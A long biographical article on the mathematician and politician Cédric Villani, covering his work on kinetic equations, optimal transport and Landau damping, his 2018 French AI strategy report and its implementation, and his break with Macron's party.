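# Cédric Villani: mathematician, member of the French Parliament and adviser on artificial intelligence

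## Training, mathematical work and the 2010 Fields Medal

Cédric Villani, born in 1973 in Brive-la-Gaillarde, is a French mathematician and former member of the National Assembly, the lower house of Parliament. He works mainly on the equations that describe gases and plasmas. In 2010 he received the Fields Medal, which the International Mathematical Union awards every four years to mathematicians under 40. From 2009 to 2017 he directed the Institut Henri Poincaré, a mathematics institute in Paris. He then sat in Parliament until 2022 and led the inquiry behind France's 2018 artificial intelligence strategy. After losing his seat he returned to research, and since 2024 he has worked on Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a probability distribution varies.

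### Education and first posts

Villani prepared for the entrance examinations at the Lycée Louis-le-Grand in Paris and entered the École normale supérieure (ENS) in 1992, in fourth place according to the University of Santiago de Compostela's *Cédric Villani*. He studied there until 1996 and stayed on as a tutor. In 1998 he completed his doctorate at Paris-Dauphine under Pierre-Louis Lions, a Fields medallist who had helped build the general theory of solutions to the Boltzmann equation. ENS Lyon appointed him professor in 2000, at age 26.

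In *Curriculum Vitae*, Villani (2012) places his research between analysis, probability and statistical physics, with geometry added later. The doctoral students he lists there include Clément Mouhot, who defended his thesis in 2004 and became his co-author on the theorem that contributed most to Villani's Fields Medal, and Alessio Figalli, who won a Fields Medal in 2018.

### How fast a gas reaches equilibrium

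When someone opens a flask of gas, the gas spreads through the room and never gathers itself back into the flask. In 1872 Ludwig Boltzmann found an equation for this. The Boltzmann equation gives the distribution of the positions and velocities of a gas's molecules over time, as they move and collide. It applies, as Desvillettes, Mouhot and Villani (2010) specify, to a thin gas whose molecules interact only through collisions of two at a time. In symbols:

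∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf = Q(f, f)

Here f(t, x, v) is the density of molecules at position x with velocity v at time t. The term v·∇ₓf accounts for the molecules' motion between collisions, and Q accounts for the collisions.

Entropy, S = −∬ f log f dx dv, measures the disorder of the gas, and Boltzmann showed that collisions can only increase it. This troubled physicists because Newton's laws, which govern every collision, work equally well backwards in time. They came to accept the result, but for more than a century nobody could prove how quickly the entropy rises.

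In the early 1980s the Italian mathematician Carlo Cercignani proposed an answer. He conjectured that D ≥ K·H for some constant K, where H is the gap between the entropy at equilibrium and the entropy now, and D is the rate at which entropy grows. The gap would then close exponentially fast. According to *The Work of Cédric Villani*, Yau's (2010) speech in praise of the laureate at the congress where the medal was awarded, Cercignani and Alexander Bobylev found counterexamples. Villani, in part with Giuseppe Toscani, then proved that the conjecture, though false in general, is almost true: for a smooth gas that is uniform in space and has few very fast molecules, D ≥ K·H^(1+ε) holds for every ε above zero, with a K that depends on ε. Since H shrinks at the rate D, integrating the inequality shows that H falls at least as fast as a constant times t^(−1/ε). With ε = 1/10 that is 1/t¹⁰, and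 a smaller ε gives a higher power.

A gas that varies from place to place is much harder to analyse. If a box of gas is hot on the left and cold on the right, and the velocities at each point already follow the bell-shaped curve known as a Maxwellian, collisions produce no entropy, even though the gas is not in equilibrium. They produce entropy again only when molecules flying freely from one side to the other upset the local balance. Entropy can therefore rise quickly at some times and hardly at all at others.

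Desvillettes and Villani (2004), in *On the trend to global equilibrium for spatially inhomogeneous kinetic systems*, controlled this stalling and proved that the gap closes faster than any fixed power of time, however far from equilibrium the gas starts. The award announcement, IMU's *Fields Medal* (2010), describes this as the first result on the rate of convergence for such starting states. However, the theorem assumes that the solution exists and stays smooth, and that its density does not drop too low at high velocities. When Yau spoke in 2010, mathematicians could verify these assumptions only for gases that start close to equilibrium. Villani later turned the method into a general theory, which he named hypocoercivity, for systems in which friction acts on some variables and motion passes its effect on to the rest.

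### Optimal transport and curvature

Villani's work on entropy also led him into geometry through optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich rediscovered it in 1938.

Two unit masses at positions 0 and 1 on a line must fill holes at 1 and 2. One plan moves each mass one step. The other leaves the mass at 1 in place and moves the mass at 0 two steps. Judged by total squared distance, the first plan is better, with 1 + 1 = 2 against 0 + 4 = 4. Judged by plain distance, both total 2, so there is no single best plan. Squaring penalises long moves, and the square root of the lowest total, with each squared distance weighted by the mass moved, serves as a distance between distributions. If each mass in the example is one half, so that they sum to one, that distance is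 exactly 1, which matches the one-step shift of the pattern.

With this distance, every possible arrangement of a gas becomes a point in a landscape. The IMU's *Cédric Villani*, a profile written for the congress by the science writer Julie Rehmeyer, describes the picture that Felix Otto and Villani developed. Arrangements with higher entropy lie lower in the landscape, and a diffusing gas rolls downhill. The shape of the landscape depends on the curvature of the space in which the gas spreads. On a sphere, for example, the shortest routes from a patch around the north pole to a patch around the south pole fan out at the equator. Mass travelling along them is more spread out halfway than at either end, so its entropy is higher in the middle of the journey.

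John Lott and Villani turned this observation into a definition. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be two distributions at transport distance W, and let μₜ be the distribution a fraction t of the way along an optimal path between them. The space has curvature at least K if such a path always exists with

S(μₜ) ≥ (1−t)·S(μ₀) + t·S(μ₁) + (K/2)·t(1−t)·W²

On a smooth space, this agrees with a lower bound on Ricci curvature, the standard measure of how volumes differ from those in flat space. But the inequality involves only distances, masses and entropy, not derivatives of the space, so it also applies at a sharp corner, where the older definition cannot be used.

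Lott and Villani also proved that if a sequence of spaces all have curvature at least K and converge to another space, possibly a jagged one, that space has curvature at least K too. Karl-Theodor Sturm independently reached closely related results. According to Yau, the definition extended many theorems about smooth spaces to this wider setting. Villani wrote two reference books on optimal transport, in 2003 and 2009, the second about 1,000 pages long.

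### Landau damping

A plasma is a gas with so much energy that electrons have come loose from their atoms. Its charged particles act on one another at a distance, through the electric field that they jointly create, and over short times their collisions hardly matter. The Vlasov–Poisson equation describes this case:

∂f/∂t + v·∇ₓf + E·∇ᵥf = 0

The field E comes from the density of all the particles together. With the sign of the force reversed, the same equation describes the stars of a galaxy under gravity. The equation has no term resembling friction, it works equally well backwards in time, and the entropy stays constant.

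In 1946 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau predicted that small electric waves in a plasma fade exponentially. The physicists Malmberg and Wharton observed this effect, called Landau damping, in the laboratory in 1964. Landau had used a linearised equation, which leaves out the effect of the disturbance's field on the disturbance itself. In 1960 George Backus pointed out that the neglected term grows with time, so the approximation might fail just when the damping should appear.

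The mechanism behind the damping is phase mixing, and freely moving particles are enough to show it. Let particles circle a ring with Maxwellian velocities of variance 1, and let their density start as 1 + a·cos(kx), a wave of wavenumber k. A particle at x with velocity v started at x − vt. The density at time t is therefore the average of 1 + a·cos(k(x − vt)) over all velocities, which works out as

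1 + a·exp(−k²t²/2)·cos(kx)

For k = 1, the wave has 61% of its original height at t = 1, 14% at t = 2 and about 1% at t = 3, but no information is lost. The full distribution f still contains the wave at its original height, as ripples in velocity spaced 2π/(kt) apart. These ripples get finer over time and cancel when added up over all velocities. If every particle reversed direction at t = 3, the wave would be back at t = 6.

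Real plasmas show this memory. In 1968 Malmberg and colleagues disturbed a plasma, let it settle, disturbed it again, and later recorded a third pulse that they had not applied. *Remarks on Landau damping* (Nguyen, 2025) gives a simple rule for the timing of such an echo. A ripple with frequency k in space and η in velocity produces a pulse of electric field at time η/k, when its variation in velocity smooths out. Two ripples interact through the nonlinear term and create a third, whose frequencies are the sums of theirs. For example, a ripple with k = 10 and η = 20 pulses at t = 2, and one with k = −9 and η = −9 pulses at t = 1. Their echo has k = 1 and η = 11, so it arrives at t = 11, long after both have faded. Echoes can set off further echoes, and a long enough chain might undo the damping altogether.

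Before 2009, mathematicians had shown only that some damped solutions of the full equation exist, without knowing which starting states lead to them. Mouhot and Villani (2009), in *On Landau damping*, closed the gap. Their theorem rests on these conditions:

- The particles move in a periodic box, so that waves cannot be arbitrarily long.
- The undisturbed plasma is uniform in space, and its velocity distribution is analytic (smooth enough to equal its own power series near each point) and stable under the linearised equation.
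- The force is no more singular at short range than the electric or gravitational force.
- The disturbance is small in a norm that measures analytic smoothness.

Under these conditions, the force dies out exponentially and the density becomes uniform in both the far future and the far past. Because of the ripples, the full distribution settles only in the sense of averages. Its limit depends on the starting state and generally differs from the one linear theory predicts. For gravity, the stability condition requires the box to be smaller than the Jeans length, the scale beyond which matter starts to clump.

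Mouhot and Villani had to deal with a solution that keeps getting rougher in velocity, so that no ordinary measure of smoothness stays bounded. They used norms that move along with the free particles and compare the plasma at each moment with what free flight alone would have produced. They then solved the equation by a Newton scheme, a sequence of linear problems in which each one corrects the error left by the last, and the errors shrink extremely fast. At every stage they had to bound the echoes. They could do this because an echo arrives late and acts at nearly isolated moments, so the total response grows slowly enough to be controlled by giving up a little smoothness.

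In *Landau damping*, a short companion note, Mouhot and Villani (2009) call the outcome convergence "for no reason", because no quantity such as entropy drives it. They also compare it to the KAM theorem of mechanics, according to which much of the regular motion of a solvable system survives a small disturbance.

### What later work did to the theorem

The requirement of analytic smoothness looked severe, and most later research has examined how much of it is necessary. Smoothness can be measured using Gevrey classes, in which the components of a function at frequency η shrink like exp(−λ|η|^s), with s = 1 for analytic functions. The original proof covered values of s slightly below 1, and a rough calculation by Mouhot and Villani suggested that problems would start below s = 1/3. In 2016 Jacob Bedrossian, Nader Masmoudi and Mouhot proved damping for every s above 1/3. Grenier, Nguyen and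 Rodnianski gave a short, elementary proof for the same range in *Landau damping for analytic and Gevrey data* (2020).

The number 1/3 comes from the combined growth over successive echoes. Suppose a background wave of amplitude ε passes a ripple with velocity frequency η through the wavenumbers k, k − 1, ..., 1. To leading order, the step from wavenumber m multiplies the ripple by εη/m³. If εη = 1000, the ten steps from m = 10 to m = 1 multiply it by about 20 billion. In general, the largest total gain grows roughly like exp(3(εη)^(1/3)). To offset this growth, the starting state's high frequencies must be fainter by at least the same factor.

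Below the threshold the theorem can fail. In *Nonlinear echoes and Landau damping with insufficient regularity*, Bedrossian (2018) measured the size of disturbances in a Sobolev norm, which uses only a finite number of derivatives. For gravitational forces, Bedrossian constructed disturbances, as small as one likes in this norm, whose echoes drive the solution arbitrarily far from the linear prediction. The theorem of Mouhot and Villani therefore does not extend in general to such data. The result for electric forces was weaker. Any extension would have to use some further property of the background plasma, because the estimates break down when the background is very faint. Slow damping remained possible in both cases. The constructed disturbances are analytic, so the failure comes from measuring their smallness in too weak a norm.

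In November 2026, *Infinitely Many Plasma Echo Cascades and Sobolev Norm Divergence* (Luo, 2026) went further for electric forces. Luo gave a single solution, near a fixed stable plasma, that contains infinitely many chains of echoes. Its electric field dies away, so an instrument measuring the field would record ordinary Landau damping. The distribution also converges when measured by its first 18 derivatives, but a norm that counts 1,000 derivatives grows without limit as the plasma's fine structure becomes increasingly irregular. Luo's starting states lie exactly at s = 1/3, where other mathematicians had already proved stability for data with somewhat weaker high frequencies. Together, the two results determine the boundary up to a constant factor.

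The periodic box is the other restriction. In unbounded space, particles can fly apart, which weakens echoes, but very long waves barely damp. In 2025 Nguyen described the problem as solved for forces that fade at long range and for one special velocity distribution, but still open for general uniform plasmas in three dimensions. *Nonlinear Landau damping for the unconfined Vlasov-Poisson system in 2D* (2026) addresses the two-dimensional case. Real plasmas also have some collisions, which help damping. According to *Stability of Plasma Echo Growth and the Sharp Sobolev Stability Threshold* (2026), damping of Gevrey disturbances then holds uniformly, however weak the collisions are.

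Bedrossian (2026), in *Formalization of Landau damping in the Vlasov–Poisson equations in Lean*, translated the theorem and its proof into Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. This version covers all s between 1/3 and 1, but only faint background plasmas. AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude models, wrote all the code under Bedrossian's direction, working from lecture notes that follow the later, simpler proofs. Bedrossian calls the original proof "revolutionary", but much more complicated than the result turned out to need.

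### The medal, the institute and the book

Villani was one of four mathematicians awarded the Fields Medal on 19 August 2010 at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Hyderabad (Arnoux 2010, *"Math Nobel" at extreme theoretical end of ITER*). The International Mathematical Union's official citation credits him with proving nonlinear Landau damping and the convergence of solutions of the Boltzmann equation to equilibrium. The accompanying text also mentions his pioneering use of optimal transport in geometry. Yau predicted that Villani would have a "spectacular career" and greatly influence the direction of analysis.

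By then Villani had been running the IHP for a year. He took over in July 2009, directly after a semester at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where he did much of the work on Landau damping. The IHP hosts thematic terms that bring specialists to Paris. Villani describes the post as a mix of research and administration. He also coordinated CARMIN, a structure that joins the IHP with CIRM, CIMPA and the IHÉS, three other French institutes of international mathematics. He sat on the scientific committee for a conference that the IHP held in memory of Cercignani in February 2011.

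The medal brought him an audience well beyond mathematics. In 2012 he published "Théorème vivant", which describes how he and Mouhot arrived at their theorem on Landau damping and how his work on gases grew out of Cercignani's. Malcolm DeBevoise's English translation, "Birth of a Theorem", appeared in 2015. That year Villani also published a book on creativity with the composer Karol Beffa. He lectured at the Royal Institution in London on his own theorem and on the work of the mathematician John Nash, and gave a TED talk in Vancouver in 2016. He left the IHP in 2017, the year he entered Parliament.

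## Election to Parliament and the 2018 report on artificial intelligence

In May 2017, days after Emmanuel Macron won the French presidency, his party, La République En Marche (LREM, now Renaissance), named Villani as its candidate in Essonne's 5th constituency. LREM was a year old, and about half of its candidates had never held elected office. The constituency lies south-west of Paris and includes part of the Saclay plateau, which has one of the country's largest concentrations of universities and laboratories. Villani won about 47% of the vote in the first round and 69.36% in the second, on 18 June.

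In the National Assembly he sat on the laws committee and joined OPECST, the joint office through which deputies and senators assess scientific and technological choices. By December 2017 he was its first vice-president, under the senator Gérard Longuet. He thought the office had too little influence. When Québec's chief scientist addressed the office on 7 December, Villani replied that France had no equivalent post and that the research council under the Prime Minister had probably not met for two years. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2017) records the exchange.

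### The AI mission

On 8 September 2017, Prime Minister Édouard Philippe asked Villani to propose a national strategy for artificial intelligence. In his letter, Philippe set the aims of making France and Europe as competitive as possible in AI and ensuring that the whole of society gained from it, without widening inequalities. The mission was meant to last four months, but it took six because Villani found the subject so complex.

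Villani was not a specialist in AI. In the foreword to the mission's report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle*, Villani (2018) admits that as a young mathematician in the 1990s he badly underestimated the field. He told OPECST that about ten years earlier he had warned a close collaborator who was moving into AI that not much was happening there. One of the surprises that changed his mind was that recent AI papers cited his books on optimal transport.

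Six people worked with Villani: Marc Schoenauer, a machine learning researcher at the national computer science institute Inria; Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin from the Conseil national du numérique, the government's advisory council on digital affairs; and Bertrand Rondepierre, an engineer from the defence procurement agency. Two reports on AI had already appeared in early 2017, one from the previous government and one from OPECST, so the team could spend less time assessing the current situation and more on how France could reach its goals.

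By December they had heard from about 250 people, mostly at round tables, and had opened an online consultation to which thousands of citizens eventually contributed. The witnesses included Yann LeCun of Facebook, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, LinkedIn's founder Reid Hoffman, trade unions, Amnesty International and the Chief Rabbi of France. Villani also travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, London, Tel Aviv and several other cities.

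In his progress report to OPECST, on the same morning as the Québec visit, Villani set out six lines of work: industry, data, jobs and training, ecology, ethics, and research. He had been most struck by the testimony of scientists who had left French universities for Google or Facebook. They told him that they now had more freedom as well as more money, because they could buy equipment or run a huge calculation without asking permission or filling in grant applications. He had assumed that they gave up freedom in return for money.

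The mission published its report on 28 March 2018. The next day Villani presented it at the Collège de France in Paris, where Macron closed the event by announcing the national strategy. On 5 April Villani answered questions from OPECST and the Assembly's economic affairs committee, and the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 14* (2018) records the discussion. He explained there that he had chosen the report's title because the French word "sens" means both "direction" and "meaning", and because AI also needed explaining. The English edition is called "For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence".

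### A definition, and what it left open

In the report, Villani and his team describe AI as a research programme that aims to understand and reproduce human cognition, more than as a well-defined field. The working definition he gave to OPECST, which he revised in 2026, was looser. He described AI as a very mixed set of techniques that let an algorithm give answers so subtle that one would have thought they required human intelligence. By April he had concluded that nobody should look for a precise definition.

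Villani preferred to distinguish between methods of artificial intelligence. Expert systems apply rules written by people, statistical learning finds patterns in a large number of examples, and exploration has a program try things out for itself. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from strong human players' games and then explored new moves. Exploration works in Go because a computer can evaluate the strength of a position, but Villani said it does not suit medical diagnosis, because no computer can work out by trial whether a patient will die. The method also affects legal liability. If a system has learned from examples, a court may need to know who collected them and who checked for bias.

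The lack of a definition caused the most trouble over weapons. Villani told the April hearing that everyone agreed on banning killer robots, but nobody knew how to define them precisely enough for a law. The report covers lethal autonomous weapons in its part on ethics, alongside predictive policing. In their summary, the team call for a public debate on such uses and ask whether there are decisions where a machine should never replace human judgement, however fallible. They also make defence one of their four priority sectors.

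Villani and his team gave little weight to the possibility of machines escaping human control. The report's summary sets aside "speculative" concerns about threats to humanity's existence and focuses on everyday algorithms that already affect people's lives. In April Villani went further, saying that the danger "for now and for a long time" was not that AI would become autonomous. He attributed this view to his whole team, to every expert in Europe working on the subject, and to world leaders in the field such as LeCun. Expert opinion was less united than he claimed. Russell, whom the mission had heard, had been warning publicly for several years that humans might lose control of highly capable systems. Villani's own fears concerned people: companies that deepened inequality, political manipulation of the kind attributed to Cambridge Analytica, and rivals who would turn the technology against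 one another.

### The proposals

The longest part of the report is about data. Learning algorithms need large collections of examples, and a few very large companies benefited from most of them. Villani and his team wanted the state to encourage companies to pool their data, acting as a trusted third party, and in some cases to force them to open data of public interest. They did not think France and Europe necessarily needed a "European Google" to catch up. They also wanted researchers to gain the right to mine texts and databases automatically. Villani defended the EU's new data protection regulation, the GDPR, arguing that people share their data only if they trust whoever receives it.

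To avoid spreading money thinly, the mission chose four sectors: health, transport, the environment and defence. In each, France or Europe had existing strengths, the public interest was large, and little would happen without state action. Each sector was to get a shared platform with data, software and computing power, and "sandboxes" in which companies could test products under temporarily lighter rules. The state would also use public purchasing, worth nearly €70 billion a year, to support European suppliers.

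The team proposed a network of interdisciplinary AI research institutes across the country, known as 3IA. Villani spoke of four to six. They would be "free zones" with little paperwork and substantial salary supplements, his response to what the departing scientists had told him. The mission also asked for a supercomputer designed for AI and a doubling of public researchers' early-career pay. It did not expect universities to match the salaries of the American companies, but thought the gap had grown wide enough to deter even graduates committed to public research.

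Villani called the report's section on work the vaguest, because economists disagreed about how many jobs AI would destroy or create. His team therefore proposed a permanent public laboratory to forecast changes and try out responses, starting with the workers whose jobs were most at risk. The team also questioned how France pays for vocational training. Employers contribute in proportion to their payroll, so a small company that writes software for driverless cars may capture much of the industry's value and pay almost nothing towards retraining the people whose work it changes. The team suggested negotiations across a whole production chain instead of a single industry. It also wanted France to train three times as many people in AI within three years.

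On ecology, Villani's team warned in the report that by 2040 the world's demand for data storage could exceed the available silicon. Villani thought AI could save energy but also used a lot of it. The team proposed a public platform for comparing the environmental impact of digital products, support for low-energy chips, and the release of public data on weather, energy, farming and biodiversity by 2019. Villani also recommended concentrating calculations in dedicated centres, where operators could reuse the heat.

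The ethical proposals start from the difficulty of explaining what a learning system does. The head of a leading European laboratory had told Villani that AI specialists resembled alchemists, who knew which spell to use but not why it worked. The team wanted more research on explanation but did not want to wait for it. They proposed a body of sworn public experts who could audit algorithms and databases for the courts, for regulators or for the Defender of Rights, France's ombudsman. These auditors would often not need to read the code. To test a recruitment site, for example, they could submit many CVs from women and men with identical careers and compare the interviews and salaries offered. They would have to make sure the company did not show them a different version from the one in use, as carmakers had done in emissions tests.

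Developers would also have to assess a system's risk of discrimination before using it, in a process modelled on the GDPR's privacy assessments. The mission saw a gap in the GDPR, which covers only personal data. Police can use statistics that name nobody to send more patrols into a particular neighbourhood, which affects everyone who lives there. A national ethics committee would organise public debate and advise the government.

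In the last part, on inclusion, the team set a target of 40% women among students of digital subjects by 2020. Villani admitted that this was ambitious, since the share of women among those entering the ENS in mathematics was if anything lower than 25 years before. He argued for inclusion on technical as well as civic grounds, because databases that reflect only part of society produce less accurate systems.

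### Criticism in 2018

At the April hearing the deputy Marie-Noëlle Battistel said that the mission had covered data thoroughly but software and technology much less, and asked what its proposals would cost. Villani answered that researchers around the world shared their algorithms, so competition was fiercer over data. He cited a medical study in which the results depended far more on the quality of the database than on the choice of algorithm. The team had made many cost estimates but deliberately left them out of the report. The sums for research, transport or defence differed so much in scale, he said, that a total would have meant adding cabbages to carrots. This is a reason to omit a total, but not to omit figures for individual measures. Without those figures, Parliament could not compare the government's budget with what the mission had thought necessary.

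During a hearing, a member of the public asked online whether France could hope to lead while helping American and Asian giants to set up there. DeepMind, Samsung, Fujitsu and IBM had all announced new or larger research efforts in France on the day of the report's launch. Villani saw no contradiction and said protectionism would make France lose the momentum that had attracted them. But he also warned that these laboratories would absorb French researchers unless public research improved. His support for the companies' arrival therefore depended on the government carrying out the report's research proposals.

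The consultant Olivier Ezratty, on his blog Opinions Libres (2018), found the report's introduction admirably written and free of technocratic language, "at least at the beginning". The artist Grégory Chatonsky was harsher. In *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, he asked what could give AI meaning if not culture, and objected that the mission had set culture aside in the first pages of its report. In his view, much of Silicon Valley's activity consists of turning stories into a shared imagination, and a country known abroad for its art should have seen this.

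Villani and his team had considered the point. Their introduction suggests that the alliance of fiction and research may be the essence of AI, and the report includes short stories by two science fiction writers. They explained that AI affected every sector, including culture, and that covering them all would have made the document indigestible. But Chatonsky was right about policy, because neither the six main parts nor the five annexes, which cover education, health, agriculture, transport and defence, contain a programme for the arts.

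### What the government did with the report

Macron promised €1.5 billion for AI over his five-year term. Villani pointed out that the previous government's report had envisaged the same sum over about ten years. The promise covered research, defence and some industrial development, and Villani hoped that money for training would follow.

In November 2025 France's national audit office, the Cour des comptes, reviewed the strategy's progress in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. The report sorts the mission's recommendations into those the state had largely carried out in 2018–2022, those it carried out in the following phase, up to 2025, and those still mostly to be done. About a third were in the last group. The classification is fairly generous, since a recommendation counts as carried out if the state did most of it, and the auditors relied partly on information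 from the national AI coordinator, the official in charge of the strategy.

The spending shows the government's priorities more clearly. The court compared what the state had planned for 2018–2022 with what it committed:

| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Economy | 390 | 114 |
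| Higher education, excluding doctorates | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

These figures are approximate because the money came mostly from existing programmes and officials had great difficulty reconstructing where it had gone. But research clearly received more than planned, by about a third, while support for the economy received less than a third of its budget. Higher education courses received nothing, although the mission had wanted to triple the number of people trained.

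The research money funded four institutes, in Paris, Nice, Grenoble and Toulouse, which an international jury chose in 2019 and which had 150 research chairs between them. Inria estimates that in four years they brought together more than 500 researchers and trained over 13,000 people a year, which made up for some of the missing courses. They were less successful in attracting scientists from abroad, with only 8% of the chairs, or about 12, being international. In an earlier evaluation, in 2023, the Cour des comptes concluded that the priority given to research had kept France from falling behind.

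The supercomputer, named Jean Zay, opened at Saclay in 2019. It ran at 16 petaflops (16 million billion calculations a second), compared with 25 for Switzerland's Piz Daint and 200 for the American Summit. By 2022 the state had more than doubled the machine's power, but demand still exceeded capacity after every extension. Its waste heat warms the equivalent of 1,000 homes, much as Villani had recommended.

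The government also adopted the mission's idea of a national coordinator and appointed one in February 2018, before the report was published. The mission had wanted the coordinator to have access to a shared pool of about thirty specialists. But the court found that the coordinator had little more than a deputy, that over twenty bodies had a direct role in the system, and that officials had gradually stopped tracking results.

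Villani and his team had written that their proposals made sense only together. The government instead concentrated on research, where it could act quickly through existing institutions. It meant to correct this from 2023 by spreading AI through the economy, but then had to divert money to generative AI, which it had not foreseen. Villani had not foreseen it either; in 2017 he told OPECST that AI was still very bad at really understanding a text. By June 2025 the state had used only 35% of the €1.1 billion planned for this phase, and AI had not spread among companies as hoped.

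The Cour des comptes identified five challenges that the strategy had neglected: training and the labour market, adoption by companies, access to data, computer chips, and the use of AI in public administration. The 2018 report contains proposals on all five.

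## The break with Macron's party and the defeat of 2022

The AI strategy was one of two large tasks that the government gave Villani in his first months as a deputy. The other came from the education minister, Jean-Michel Blanquer, who wanted to improve mathematics teaching because French pupils were doing badly in international tests. Villani worked with Charles Torossian, a mathematician and school inspector, and in February 2018 they delivered 21 recommendations. They wanted children to be introduced to all four operations of arithmetic in the first year of primary school, and to handle objects and talk about what they were doing before writing symbols. They also asked for more training for primary teachers, and for "mathematics laboratories" where secondary teachers could work together.

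The recommendations needed no legislation, and the ministry took up many of them in a national mathematics plan. But Blanquer's reform of the lycée, which began in 2019, let pupils in the general stream drop mathematics as a separate subject at about 16. The government partly reversed this in 2023.

In 2019 Villani wrote a report on research funding with Antoine Petit, head of the national research centre CNRS, and Sylvie Retailleau, president of Paris-Saclay University. They wanted the national research agency to have more money and to accept a larger share of applications. The research law of December 2020 aimed to do both. Villani also wrote briefings on quantum technologies for OPECST, an office that advises Parliament but cannot make law, and presided over it from 2020 to 2022. After two years as a deputy, he told Revue Politique et Parlementaire that the Assembly talked about science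 often enough but had trouble connecting it with other issues, such as the insulation of buildings.

He also campaigned with the communist deputy Sébastien Jumel over Maurice Audin, a young mathematician who disappeared in Algiers in 1957. In September 2018 Macron acknowledged that French soldiers had tortured Audin and were responsible for his death.

Villani's best-known bill, which reached the Assembly in October 2020, aimed to restrict some forms of hunting and intensive farming, as well as the use of wild animals in circuses and dolphin shows. It did not become law, but a separate bill from Macron's majority did in November 2021. That law bans mink farms and phases out dolphin shows and wild animals in travelling circuses, but does not address hunting or intensive farming.

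### The Paris campaign

By the time the Assembly debated his bill, Villani had broken with LREM. The quarrel began over the party's candidate for mayor of Paris in the March 2020 election, in which the Socialist mayor, Anne Hidalgo, was seeking a second term. On 10 July 2019 LREM chose Benjamin Griveaux, a former government spokesman and early supporter of Macron. Villani conceded before the party announced its decision. According to Bernama's *Macron party picks loyalist to run for Paris mayor next year* (2019), he said the choice had been "known long in advance". Ordinary members had no say in choosing candidates for mayor, and others besides Villani criticised the process as undemocratic.

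On 2 September, Griveaux published a long letter to party members, Research Professional News reported. He regretted that Villani was likely to stand against him and had not answered an offer to work together. Two days later, Villani announced that he was running. Villani called the selection "flawed", and a poll that month put the two men level behind Hidalgo, according to Euronews (2019).

His complaint soon widened from the committee to political parties in general. He told voters that party machines held back the debate of ideas, and he presented his scientific training as an alternative. Pulse Uganda's *A Mathematician Tackles Political Calculus in Paris* describes a December speech in which he asked a full Trianon theatre, "Is a scientist in politics incongruous?" His programme included more direct democracy, less pollution and more housing. He wanted to extend the capital beyond its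 ring road and abolish two of the five layers of local administration. Les Jours also noted his plans to design a transport strategy with artificial intelligence and to move the Eurostar terminus from the Gare du Nord to either the Gare de l'Est or Seine-Saint-Denis.

LREM's case against Villani rested partly on party discipline, since he had taken part in the contest in which it chose its candidate, and partly on electoral concerns. François Bayrou, leader of the allied party MoDem, argued that the rivalry was hurting the whole majority and that it needed a "plan B" to have any chance in Paris. He approved of the health minister, Agnès Buzyn, among others, but she told Le Quotidien du Médecin that she was fully occupied with her ministry. However, six parliamentary sources, including two who did not support Villani, told the journalists Pineau and Rose that around 20 LREM deputies were on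 his side.

### Two departures, in January and May

Macron met Villani in late January 2020 and failed to persuade him to withdraw. According to a news agency report of 27 January, preserved in the archive CIMPLE (2020), the party's leader, Stanislas Guerini, then announced that he would ask the executive committee, two days later, to confirm that Villani was no longer a member. Griveaux said his door remained open. A poll at the time put Hidalgo first with 23%, followed by Rachida Dati of the conservative party Les Républicains.

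LREM expelled Villani at the end of January 2020, and he left its group in the National Assembly of his own accord almost four months later. Some later biographies say that he left the party in May 2020, but they confuse the party with the group. The Anglo-American Press Association of Paris, whose members met him on 11 February, refers to his expulsion as a fact in its account of the meeting. When he joined a new group in May, Le Quotidien du Médecin explained that the party had already expelled him but that he had still been sitting with its deputies.

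Griveaux withdrew on 14 February, after someone published intimate messages and images attributed to him. Villani offered Griveaux his support within two hours and called the attack a serious threat to democracy. According to The Irish Times' *Maverick mathematician’s odds shrink after Paris mayoral rival sunk*, Villani stood to gain most. LREM removed that advantage within days by nominating Buzyn, whom Bayrou had suggested.

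In the first round, on 15 March, Villani's lists came fifth with just under 8% of the vote. Hidalgo had about 29%, Dati 23% and Buzyn 17%. If every Villani voter had supported Buzyn, she would have overtaken Dati but not Hidalgo. The split may have kept Macron's camp from finishing second, but there is little reason to think it changed who became mayor. The pandemic delayed the second round until 28 June, when Hidalgo won. Villani won a seat on the council of the 14th arrondissement, in the south of Paris, but none on the city council.

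### Écologie Démocratie Solidarité

On 19 May 2020, between the two rounds of the Paris election, 17 deputies formed the group Écologie Démocratie Solidarité (EDS). Matthieu Orphelin, a former LREM deputy and environmental campaigner, chaired it. The official list from the Assemblée nationale (2020) includes Villani and Delphine Batho, a former Socialist ecology minister.

The founders argued that the pandemic called for more social and environmental ambition. In their press release, Ecologie Démocratie Solidarité (2020) promised to fight the use of low taxes and weak social protection to compete with other countries, to bring production back to France through industrial policy, and to develop science "in the service of humans". They wanted to influence the government's economic recovery plan from the start. Blitz Quotidiano reported that the group described itself as independent, belonging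 to neither the majority nor the opposition. But when Orphelin introduced the group in the Assemblée nationale, one heckler called its members rebels and another asked whether it was in the majority or not, according to the transcript of *Question au Gouvernement n° 3036*.

Villani was one of seven members of LREM's group who left to join EDS. The group had 295 members four days before EDS appeared, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Scrutin sur l’ensemble du projet de loi relatif à diverses dispositions* (2020). The departures left it with 288, one short of an absolute majority in the 577-seat Assembly. LREM had started the term with 314, so most of the decline had come earlier.

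The loss was mainly symbolic, because EDS could embarrass the government but could not block its bills. L'Echo du Mardi pointed out that the government could still count on 46 MoDem deputies and about ten from the centre-right party Agir, which gave it more than 340 votes. A week later another new group, Agir ensemble, reduced LREM to 281 deputies, according to Revue Politique et Parlementaire, but that group supported Macron.

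EDS ceased to exist in October 2020, after five months, when departures left it with fewer than the 15 deputies required for a parliamentary group. Each group receives speaking time and one day a year on which it sets the Assembly's agenda. The animal welfare bill had come up on EDS's day, shortly before the group ended. Villani spent the rest of his term without a group. He joined Génération écologie, Batho's small green party. In May 2022 the party entered the left-wing alliance NUPES alongside Jean-Luc Mélenchon's La France insoumise, the Socialists, the Communists and the larger green party.

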